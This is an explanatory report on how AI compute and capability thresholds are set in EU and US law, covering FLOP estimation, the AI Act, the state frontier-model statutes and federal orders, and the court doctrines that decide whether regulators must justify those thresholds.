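# Giving reasons for compute and capability thresholds in AI regulation

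## What the thresholds are and what it means to justify them

Laws on artificial intelligence increasingly single out the most advanced models for extra duties. Under a compute threshold, these duties begin once the computing power used to train a model passes a set amount. The European Union and three US states have such thresholds in law, aimed at the makers of the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A capability threshold depends on what a model has shown it can do, such as give real help with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon.

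Both kinds of threshold involve choosing where to draw a line, and the companies it disadvantages may ask a public body to explain that choice, sometimes in court. No court is known to have ruled on a compute threshold. The nearest litigation concerns a different California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what their training data contains. A district court denied a request by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to block that law, and the state has asked the federal appeals court to affirm, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

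### Counting training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations that go into training a model. The totals are enormous, so laws write them as powers of ten: 10^26 is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.)

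One way to reach the total starts from the hardware. Multiply the number of chips (N) by the seconds they ran (L), their peak speed (H) and the share of that peak they achieved in practice (U):

C = N × L × H × U

The last term matters because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it at 20 to 60 per cent for language models.

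The other way starts from the model itself:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments it processes in training. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction. A second pass uses about four more to work out how to adjust every parameter, which brings the total to six. The formula fits dense language models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time, and for those P counts only the active ones.

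Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used 16,384 chips with a peak speed near 10^15 FLOP per second. If they ran at 40 per cent of that peak, the hardware formula gives the same total after about 67 days. A more detailed count by Erben and colleagues, which accounts for the longer texts in the training data, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. Both totals are about four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and well below the American threshold of 10^26.

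Deciding which compute counts toward a threshold is harder than adding it up. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities toward the 10^25 threshold. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose outputs the developer uses to teach a smaller one (distillation). California's definition covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have different totals under the two sets of rules.

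The Commission also accepts estimates that the developer believes to be accurate within 30 per cent. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 10^23 model from a 10^25 model, but not to determine whether a model with an estimate near the threshold is above or below it.

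### The thresholds themselves

The EU's threshold is in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model falls in the "systemic risk" category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them unless its developer shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate individual models as systemic-risk, whatever their training compute.

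The Commission's guidelines use the 10^23 figure at an earlier step, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model meets the indicator if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission accepts that some models that meet the indicator are not general-purpose and that some that don't meet it are. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose because its abilities are too narrow.

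The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when releasing it and must report critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth over a billion dollars.

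New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up with the same figures as California's law. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the original act also required that a model cost more than 100 million dollars in compute, and it covered models distilled from frontier models. The amended version dropped both provisions. Illinois followed with its own statute, Senate Bill 315, which added a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the statute's definitions materially identical to those of the other two states.

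No binding federal threshold remains. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 figure, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and President Trump revoked it on taking office. The Commerce Department's export rule of January 2025 was also withdrawn. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bring 10^26 back as federal law and classify developers by size. A large developer would have revenue above 50 million dollars and at least 1 billion dollars of AI development spending over three years. For a very large developer, the figures would be 5 billion dollars in revenue and 10 billion in spending. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July 2026.

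| Threshold | Who set it | What it triggers | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51: more than 10^25 FLOP | European Parliament and Council, 2024 | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | In force; duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Commission guidelines: more than 10^23 FLOP, plus language, image or video generation | European Commission, July 2025 | Indication that a model is general-purpose; duties on documentation, copyright policy and a public summary of training data | In use, not binding |
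| California SB 53: more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | California Legislature, 2025 | Transparency and incident reports; for large developers, a published risk framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended: same figures | New York Legislature, 2025 and 2026 | As in California, plus registration with the state's financial regulator for large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
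| Illinois SB 315: same figures | Illinois General Assembly, 2026 | As in California, plus registration and yearly outside audits for large developers | Registration from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Executive Order 14110: more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | President Biden, October 2023 | Reports to the Commerce Department on training, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
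| Export rule on model weights: 10^26 operations | Commerce Department, January 2025 | Licence needed to export the parameters of unpublished ("closed-weight") models | Withdrawn; in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925): more than 10^26 operations, plus size tiers | Bill by Rep. Jay Obernolte and five co-sponsors | Risk framework and yearly audit; for very large developers, assessment by licensed verifiers | Pending in committee |

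The state laws may change. According to the law firm Davis Polk, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 raised the prospect of federal lawsuits against states over AI laws the administration considers excessive. The White House has also urged Congress to override such laws.

Almost every number in the table measures compute or money. The EU scheme uses compute as a proxy for capability. The state laws set compute thresholds but leave capability thresholds to companies. In California, a large developer must define and assess its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state requires some justification from these developers, since one that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days.

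### What a justification has to do

A company that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has legal duties that a rival using 0.9 × 10^25 may not have, and it will want to know why the threshold falls between them. Public bodies often have to give reasons for such choices. The EU's founding treaties require its institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, including legislation. In the United States, federal agencies that make rules after public comment must publish a statement of the rules' basis and purpose, but Congress and the state legislatures can generally pass statutes without one.

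The duty to give reasons exists partly for the people a rule governs. They can comply with a rule they dislike and still contest it, or vote against those who made it, but only if they know what it was supposed to achieve. Courts need the reasons too. Few judges could say whether 10^25 operations is a better threshold than 3 × 10^25, and most would be reluctant to try, but they can check whether the number follows from the official explanation. Without an explanation, they must either accept the number without scrutiny or invent a rationale themselves.

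Having to give reasons can also affect a decision before anyone challenges it. Officials who must write down why they chose 10^23 have to look at which models fall on either side of it, and may change their minds. Something like this happened with the Commission's guidelines. The draft set the indicator at 10^22, as the law firm Freshfields points out, and the final version raised it tenfold, with a footnote giving the reason. The duty also has drawbacks. Building a file takes months, and a practised legal department can write a respectable paragraph for almost any decision after the event, so it is not enough to check that a paragraph exists.

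The Commission explained how it chose the 10^23 indicator. A recital in the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. The Commission wanted one number that is easy to check, so it used 10^23, which it took to be the typical training compute of a model that size.

The European Commission's evidence for that reason is a list of eight unnamed models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, trained with 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The middle of the list is around 1.5 × 10^23, and the threshold of 10^23 is the nearest power of ten. It fits individual models only loosely, since the model with the most parameters falls below it and the one with the fewest, well short of a billion, falls above it. The list supports 10^23 as an order of magnitude but is too imprecise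 to distinguish it from 2 × 10^23. The result also depends on which models are included. The Commission removed several models below 10^23 from the earlier list because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. That may well be right, but it means that a view about who ought to be regulated helped select the data used to set the threshold.

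The stated reason may not be the one officials actually relied on. The revised list may have led them to change the number, or the Commission may have wanted to spare small developers, a concern it also mentions, and revised the list to match. Nothing in the published guidelines settles this. If anything could, it would be the drafts, the consultation replies and the expert advice officials had at the time.

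Whether the official reason for a decision was the real one can decide a case by itself. In 2019 the US Supreme Court reviewed the Commerce Secretary's plan to ask about citizenship in the national census. The Court accepted that the evidence could support the plan, but sent the decision back because the official reason, help in enforcing voting rights law, appeared contrived. The distinction between what could support a decision and why it was made also limits how far later research can help justify an existing threshold. The Joint Research Centre published the study by Erben and colleagues in 2025, a year after the EU adopted the AI Act. Its findings on how compute tracks capability are relevant to whether the 10^25 threshold is sound, but they cannot have been the legislators' reason for setting it.

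## Which thresholds a court can test for their reasons

Because a cabinet secretary decided to add the census question, the Supreme Court could ask whether the official reason for it was the real one. If Congress had put the same question in a statute, that challenge would have failed at the start, since Congress does not have to give a reason. Whether a court can test the reasons for an AI threshold also depends on who set it. The 10^26 figure has appeared in state statutes, a presidential order and a Commerce Department rule, and a company challenging it in court would have faced a different test each time.

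### Statutes

A developer just above the threshold in California's SB 53 could argue that the state violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by treating it worse than a rival just below. For ordinary economic regulation, courts apply rational-basis review, the most lenient test in US constitutional law. The statute stands if anyone can think of a legitimate purpose that the distinction might plausibly serve.

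*FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) shows how lenient the test is. Congress had required cable television operators to obtain a local franchise but exempted systems that served only buildings under common ownership. Companies that served separately owned buildings from one satellite dish saw no relevant difference and sued. The Supreme Court upheld the distinction and offered possible reasons for it, such as that systems under common ownership would usually be small and hardly worth regulating. It did not matter whether Congress had considered these reasons. A legislature may rely on rational speculation without evidence, and the challenger has to rule out every conceivable justification. The Court was especially unwilling to second-guess where a line falls, since any line excludes someone with almost as good a claim.

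California's lawyers would have little trouble with this test. They could argue that the models trained with the most compute are likely to be the most dangerous, or that the state can read reports from only a few developers. They would need no data for either argument, and the court would not ask whether 3 × 10^25 would have been a better number. Challengers occasionally win. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down Louisiana's rule that only licensed funeral homes could sell caskets, because it could find no purpose except to protect funeral homes from competition. A compute threshold that exempts smaller developers has plausible purposes other than protecting companies from competition.

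A free speech challenge is more promising. SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois require companies to publish information, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. If they applied a stricter standard, the state would have to defend the law with evidence, and it might also have to defend its choice of which developers to cover.

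xAI is testing this ground in its suit over California's training-data law. The district judge found that the company was unlikely to win and, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), criticised its reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals". A broad ruling for xAI on appeal could also affect the three states' frontier-model laws, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* points out. In a separate suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, xAI relies on both free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Neither suit involves a compute threshold. Even a victory for xAI might defeat a duty to publish without any judge considering who has to comply with it.

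### The President

Courts can stop a President who violates the Constitution, but they do not review presidential decisions for poor reasoning. The limit comes from *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). After the 1990 census, the Commerce Department counted federal employees stationed overseas, most of them in the military, as residents of their home states. Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives as a result and sued, arguing that the method was arbitrary. The Supreme Court held that the decisive act was the President's report of the results to Congress, and that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions.

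President Biden therefore never had to defend the 10^26 figure in Executive Order 14110. The order told the Commerce Secretary to define which models had to report, and the figure applied only until the Secretary did so. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that used the same number. A final rule could have been challenged in court because it would have been an agency's decision, but the department never issued one.

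### Federal agencies and two exemptions

US courts examine agencies' reasons more closely than those of any other government body. Under the APA, a company can ask a federal court to set aside a final agency rule as arbitrary and capricious if it shows that the rule injures it, which a developer above a threshold can usually do. It has six years to sue, and under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), that period starts when the rule first injures that company. The Supreme Court therefore let a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenge a 2011 rule on debit-card fees. An AI company founded in 2030 could likewise challenge a threshold that an agency set in 2026.

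Whether a court can test the reasons for a threshold depends on the statute under which the agency acted. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code covers export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad. With narrow exceptions, it exempts the Commerce Department's export-control work from the APA's rulemaking provisions and from sections 701 to 706 of title 5, which provide for judicial review and contain the arbitrary-and-capricious test. A company therefore could not have used the APA to overturn the department's January 2025 export rule on the ground that the department had explained its 10^26 threshold badly. The President must, however, notify two congressional committees of any proposed change to the export regulations and explain its intent and rationale.

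The only claims a company can still bring are that an export control violates the Constitution or that the department plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it. FedEx made both in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), a suit over its liability for what customers put in their parcels. The district court dismissed the case, and the federal appeals court in Washington affirmed in 2022. The Supreme Court has since said that the argument that an agency exceeded its powers rarely succeeds when a company makes it outside the normal review statutes.

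The exemption mattered in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Bloomberg later obtained the letter. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a few named countries, but covered foreign nationals everywhere and identified no such use. Under the APA, that mismatch between the explanation and the decision would be an obvious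 ground for challenge.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, had to rely on a different argument when it sued on 23 June. It claims that the directive exceeds the department's statutory powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. In August another federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The export-control exemption did not protect the Pentagon because it had not acted under that statute.

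The Defense Production Act, the Cold War statute that Biden's reporting requirement relied on, has a narrower exemption. Section 4559, also in title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts regulations under that act from sections 551 to 559 of title 5, which cover rulemaking, but does not mention sections 701 to 706. Agencies must still allow at least 30 days for public comment, except for urgent temporary rules, and publish written responses to the comments.

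The history of the Defense Production Act's APA exemption supports the view that courts can review regulations issued under the Act. Until 1992, the section excluded almost the whole APA. Congress then replaced that wording with the present list of excluded provisions, which omits those on judicial review. By contrast, the export-control exemption that Congress wrote in 2018 expressly excludes the judicial-review provisions. A compute threshold adopted under the Defense Production Act would therefore probably face arbitrary-and-capricious review, while the same threshold in an export rule would not. The Defense Production Act section lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

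### State agencies

New York's RAISE Act created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations to implement the law. These may include new reporting and publication duties, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office opened registration for large developers on 10 November.

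A company can contest such regulations under Article 78 of New York's civil procedure rules, the usual route for challenging state agencies. It generally has four months to file. The judge asks whether the regulation is arbitrary or lacks a rational basis. In *New York State Association of Counties v. Axelrod* (1991), the state's highest court struck down a flat cut of about 3 per cent in Medicaid payments to nursing homes because the health department had not shown a rational basis for it. On the same ground, a company could challenge an extra reporting duty that began at, say, 10^27 operations. It could not challenge the 10^26 threshold this way, because the legislature put that number in the statute.

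California has given its agencies less to do. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due by 1 January 2027. The recommendations go to the Legislature, which can ignore them. A weak report would change nobody's duties, so a company would have no decision to challenge. If the Legislature acted on the report, the new threshold would again be set by statute.

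### The European Union

EU legislators owe reasons for their laws, so a court could in principle ask the European Parliament and the Council to justify the 10^25 threshold. But getting the question before a court is difficult. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows actions to annul EU acts only within two months. The EU published the AI Act on 12 July 2024. Even with the extra days that the courts' rules allow, the deadline passed in early October 2024, ten months before the duties on general-purpose models began.

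Member states and the EU institutions can bring such actions freely. A company has to show that a law concerns it directly and individually, and the Court of Justice has read "individually" strictly since *Plaumann* (1963). In that case, a German clementine importer challenged a Commission decision that kept the customs duty on the fruit high. The Court rejected the challenge because anyone could start importing clementines at any time. Anyone with enough money and chips can train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, so an AI developer would very probably have failed for the same reason, however few developers there were in 2024.

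The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which a company can challenge more easily than legislation. Since 2009, a company has not needed to show individual concern if it challenges a "regulatory act" that concerns it directly and entails no implementing measures. The Court held in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), a case about the EU's ban on seal products, that this excludes legislation, which a delegated act is not. A developer covered by a lowered threshold could therefore sue within two months, although the Commission might argue that the developer should wait for a decision about its own model.

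The 10^23 indicator is in guidelines, which bind no company, so an action for annulment would normally fail.

Article 277 TFEU allows a company challenging a later decision to argue that the general act behind it is unlawful, even after the two-month limit for attacking that act has passed. Lawyers call this a plea of illegality. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and tells the Commission that the model nevertheless lacks high-impact capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer can challenge that decision in the General Court, the EU's court of first instance for such cases. It doesn't have to meet the *Plaumann* test, because the decision is addressed to it. It can also argue that the legislators never properly justified the 10^25 threshold. The developer could make the same argument when challenging a designation or a fine.

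The plea works only if the contested decision rests on the provision under attack, so a developer whom the Commission designated for other reasons could not use it against the compute threshold. A company also cannot use the plea to revive a challenge that it clearly could have brought in time, but this should not stop AI developers, because their chances in 2024 were so poor. If the plea succeeds, the court disapplies the threshold in that case and annuls the decision. The threshold stays in the AI Act, though the Commission could hardly keep applying it to others.

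Amazon has already used this plea against another numerical threshold, the Digital Services Act's line of 45 million monthly EU users for very large online platforms. After the Commission designated its store as one, Amazon challenged the designation and argued that the provision containing the threshold was unlawful. The General Court considered and rejected that argument in November 2025. Companies have also used the plea against Commission guidelines, notably those on competition fines, so if a decision relied on the 10^23 indicator, a company could challenge that number in court too. National courts can refer doubts about an EU law to the Court of Justice, but they will rarely have the chance here because only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models.

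### A classified threshold

All of these routes assume that the company knows what the threshold is. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order called for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides where this capability threshold lies. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order disclaims any power to create a mandatory licence and creates no rights enforceable against the government.

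A challenge to the NSA's threshold would run into trouble before a judge considered the reasons for it. The NSA is part of an agency, the Defense Department, but courts review only final actions that have legal consequences, and a developer who declines to join a voluntary scheme breaks no law. A developer might answer that the scheme is voluntary in name only, since the Commerce Department had shown ten days after the order how quickly it could force a model offline. A judge would want evidence linking that power to the scheme. The classified benchmarks would be a further obstacle, although judges can examine classified evidence in private.

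On 1 September, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four federal offices under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text and for records of its participants and legal basis. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) calls the arrangements a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and argues that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify". The suit does not ask for the classified thresholds, so the public would still not know them even if it succeeded completely. According to TechRadar, the White House has defended keeping parts of the evaluations secret by saying that tests related to national security could contain classified information.

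The government released 132 pages in mid-September. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) said in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The parties then agreed on a narrower request, and the government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, in response. On 30 October it refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the records from the government's index. One is the seven-page framework itself, and another is a draft executive order that the government identified as the record on legal authority. The rest are messages to AI companies about trusted partners.

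The government is withholding the framework partly under the exemption for classified information. Yet according to the complaint, officials acknowledged in August that it was not classified. Protect Democracy will probably press that point, but no ruling on the exemptions had been reported by early November.

### Which test applies to which threshold

| Threshold | Author | Court and route | Test |
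|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: 10^25 FLOP | European Parliament and Council | General Court, through a plea of illegality against a later decision | Adequate reasons, manifest error of assessment, proportionality |
| Any delegated act changing 10^25 | European Commission | General Court, within two months, or later through the plea | Same |
| Guidelines: 10^23 FLOP | European Commission | General Court, only through a decision that relies on them | Same |
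| Designation of a single model | European Commission | General Court, within two months, by the developer | Same, applied to the evidence on that model |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315: 10^26 | State legislatures | Federal or state court, on constitutional grounds | Rational basis; possibly stricter on free speech |
| Regulations under the RAISE Act | New York's financial regulator | New York courts under Article 78, usually within four months | Rational basis in the evidence; not arbitrary |
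| Executive Order 14110: 10^26 (revoked) | President | Federal court | Constitution and limits of presidential power |
| Export rule: 10^26 (withdrawn) | Commerce Department | Federal court | Constitution and clear excess of power; no APA review |
| Proposed reporting rule: 10^26 (never final) | Commerce Department, under the Defense Production Act | Federal court, within six years of injury, if it had become final | Probably arbitrary-and-capricious review |
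| Executive Order 14409: classified cyber capability level | NSA director | Federal court, if a developer could show legal consequences | Uncertain |

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act in court by early December 2026. The RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, so developers have had little reason to sue over it.

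## What US courts demand of an agency's explanation

A federal agency that set a compute threshold outside the export-control rules would probably face arbitrary-and-capricious review. The APA sets this standard but does not define "arbitrary", so judges have worked out its meaning case by case, relying most on a case about seat belts.

### Seat belts and airbags

From the late 1960s new American cars had to have seat belts, but too few people wore them. The Transportation Department turned to "passive restraints", meaning airbags or self-fastening belts, which protect people without any effort on their part. After years of reversals, it issued a rule in 1977 that required manufacturers to install either type in all new cars by model year 1984. The department's road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that passive restraints could prevent about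 12,000 deaths a year.

NHTSA had assumed that 60 per cent of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of them. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and never use them again. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer count on a significant safety benefit, let alone one that would justify spending a billion dollars, and repealed the requirement before it took effect. State Farm and other insurers sued.

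In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against a federal agency. It said that judges may not substitute their own view for an agency's, but that the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The Court named four failings that would normally make a rule arbitrary.

An agency's explanation fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. The insurers did not win on this point. The car industry's financial troubles had prompted the review, and the Court accepted that NHTSA could weigh costs, provided it kept in mind that Congress had put safety first. An AI agency would probably fail this test if Congress told it to consider only safety and it set a compute threshold to shield American developers from foreign competition.

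An agency's explanation also fails if it entirely ignores an important aspect of the problem, and this was NHTSA's worst mistake. If detachable belts were the trouble, the agency could have stopped accepting them and required airbags, which it still considered effective. Its explanation for the repeal did not discuss that option. All nine justices found this arbitrary. The Court added that an agency need not consider every conceivable alternative, but airbags were already in the rule. A capability threshold would be a comparable alternative to a compute threshold if the statute or an earlier draft had mentioned one.

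The third failing is an explanation that runs counter to the evidence. NHTSA rejected belts that could not be detached partly because people might fear being trapped after a crash. Yet in 1978 it had accepted such a belt, with a spool that lets out slack so the wearer can climb out, and had found no serious problem with escape. The Court said NHTSA was free to change its mind but had to explain why.

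The last failing is an explanation so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor agency expertise could account for it. The Court did not accuse NHTSA of this, and agencies seldom do it. An example would be a claim that no model trained with less than 10^26 operations could help anyone write malicious software.

The Court held, five to four, that NHTSA had not properly dismissed the benefits of detachable automatic belts. Surveys of cars with automatic belts showed that people used them more than twice as often as manual ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because those cars would not start with the belts unfastened and their buyers were unusual. The Court left that judgment to the agency's expertise, but found that NHTSA had overlooked a difference between the two kinds of belt. A driver must fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working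 until someone detaches it. Between 20 and 50 per cent of motorists already wore belts sometimes, so many of them might have left an automatic belt attached. The four dissenters on this point thought the agency's explanation was adequate, though "by no means a model".

The ruling also covers decisions made under uncertainty, as any decision on an AI threshold would be. An agency may act on incomplete evidence and use its judgment where the data do not settle the matter, but it may not simply recite the words "substantial uncertainty" as its justification. It must explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it acted before looking for more.

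### Reasons given at the time

The car manufacturers and the government offered the Supreme Court several arguments against requiring airbags, including the difficulty of fitting them in small cars. The Court refused to consider these arguments because NHTSA had not made them when it repealed the rule.

The principle comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* Managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares during a reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange the shares for stock in the new company, as other holders could, and cited court decisions on the duties that managers owe to shareholders. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal. The SEC might have had other good grounds, but it had not relied on them, so the Court sent the case back. The SEC refused again, this time citing its experience with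 reorganisations, and the Court upheld that refusal in 1947.

Government lawyers cannot defend an agency's rule in court with a new justification, though they can do so for a statute. Later research cannot make up for a poor explanation either, because judges normally look only at the record, the material the agency had before it when it decided.

The rule can be wasteful, since an agency may have to repeat a procedure only to reach the same decision. But without it, companies would comment on one set of reasons while the government kept a better set for court.

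### Objections the agency must answer

In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court temporarily blocked the agency from enforcing a rule against its challengers because the agency had likely failed to properly answer a public comment on the proposed rule.

Pollution that forms ozone drifts across state borders, and the Clean Air Act requires states to limit what they send to their neighbours. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected the plans of more than 20 states and substituted a single federal plan covering 23. To decide how much power plants and factories should spend on cutting emissions, it looked for the "knee in the curve", the point beyond which more spending would improve the air very little. It then required measures up to that cost in every state the plan covered.

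Commenters warned that courts might overturn some of the EPA's decisions to reject state plans. The federal plan would then cover fewer states, and the point past which extra spending on controls yields little further reduction in emissions might change. In the final rule the EPA added a clause under which the plan would continue in whichever states remained. Court orders soon removed 12 of the 23 states from the plan, and those 12 accounted for more than 70 per cent of the emissions it was meant to address.

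Five justices suspended the plan for the states and companies that had challenged it. The new clause showed that the EPA knew of the objection, but "awareness is not itself an explanation", Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority. The EPA had not explained why the same measures would still be cost-effective with fewer states. The agency published a fuller explanation after oral argument, but the Clean Air Act barred the Court from considering it.

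This was an interim ruling on who was likely to win, and it applied the Clean Air Act's own ban on arbitrary or capricious rules instead of the APA's. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the EPA's method did not appear to depend on the number of states. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* criticizes the Court for faulting the agency's response to a "single oblique reference" in a comment. The APA does not expressly require agencies to answer comments. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that this duty developed mostly in the lower courts and that the justices seemed to take it for granted.

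Even so, an agency would be unwise to rely on the dissent. If it proposes a compute threshold, it can expect the objection that developers are getting more capability from less training compute, so the number may stop picking out the right models. A promise to keep the threshold under review would show that the agency was aware of the problem, but under *Ohio* it would also have to explain why the number made sense despite the trend. The Court did say, however, that an agency does not have to answer every possible variation.

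### Predictions and technical judgments

Judges can make scientific mistakes. The *Ohio* opinion, as first released, repeatedly referred to nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, when the EPA was regulating nitrogen oxides, which are pollutants from burning fuel. Two other judgments are more favourable to agencies that have to make technical decisions.

*Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) concerned rules the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had adopted for considering radioactive waste, which it had to do whenever it licensed a reactor. To avoid reopening the subject each time, the rules set out a table of standard values for all reactors. The table assumed that certain wastes would release nothing harmful into the environment once in permanent storage, although no permanent storage site existed. A federal appeals court struck the rules down, but the Supreme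 Court reversed that decision 8–0.

The Court noted that the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty about permanent storage. The zero was also only one value among many, and the commission had deliberately overestimated releases elsewhere in the table. Most importantly, the commission was making predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science, where courts should be most deferential. A compute threshold is similar to that table in that it replaces an inquiry into each model with one general rule and rests on predictions about a technology that few people understand well. An agency that wanted similar deference would do well to discuss its uncertainty as openly as the commission did.

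The Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required the federal board that approves railways to report on the project's environmental effects. Its report ran to more than 3,600 pages but did not fully analyse the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. An appeals court overturned the approval for that reason, and all eight justices who took part disagreed. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, said that a court must be at its "most deferential" when an agency makes predictive or scientific judgments. He added that a fairly short explanation can be a reasoned one, and that courts should accept any reasonable and "manageable line" an agency draws around the effects it studies.

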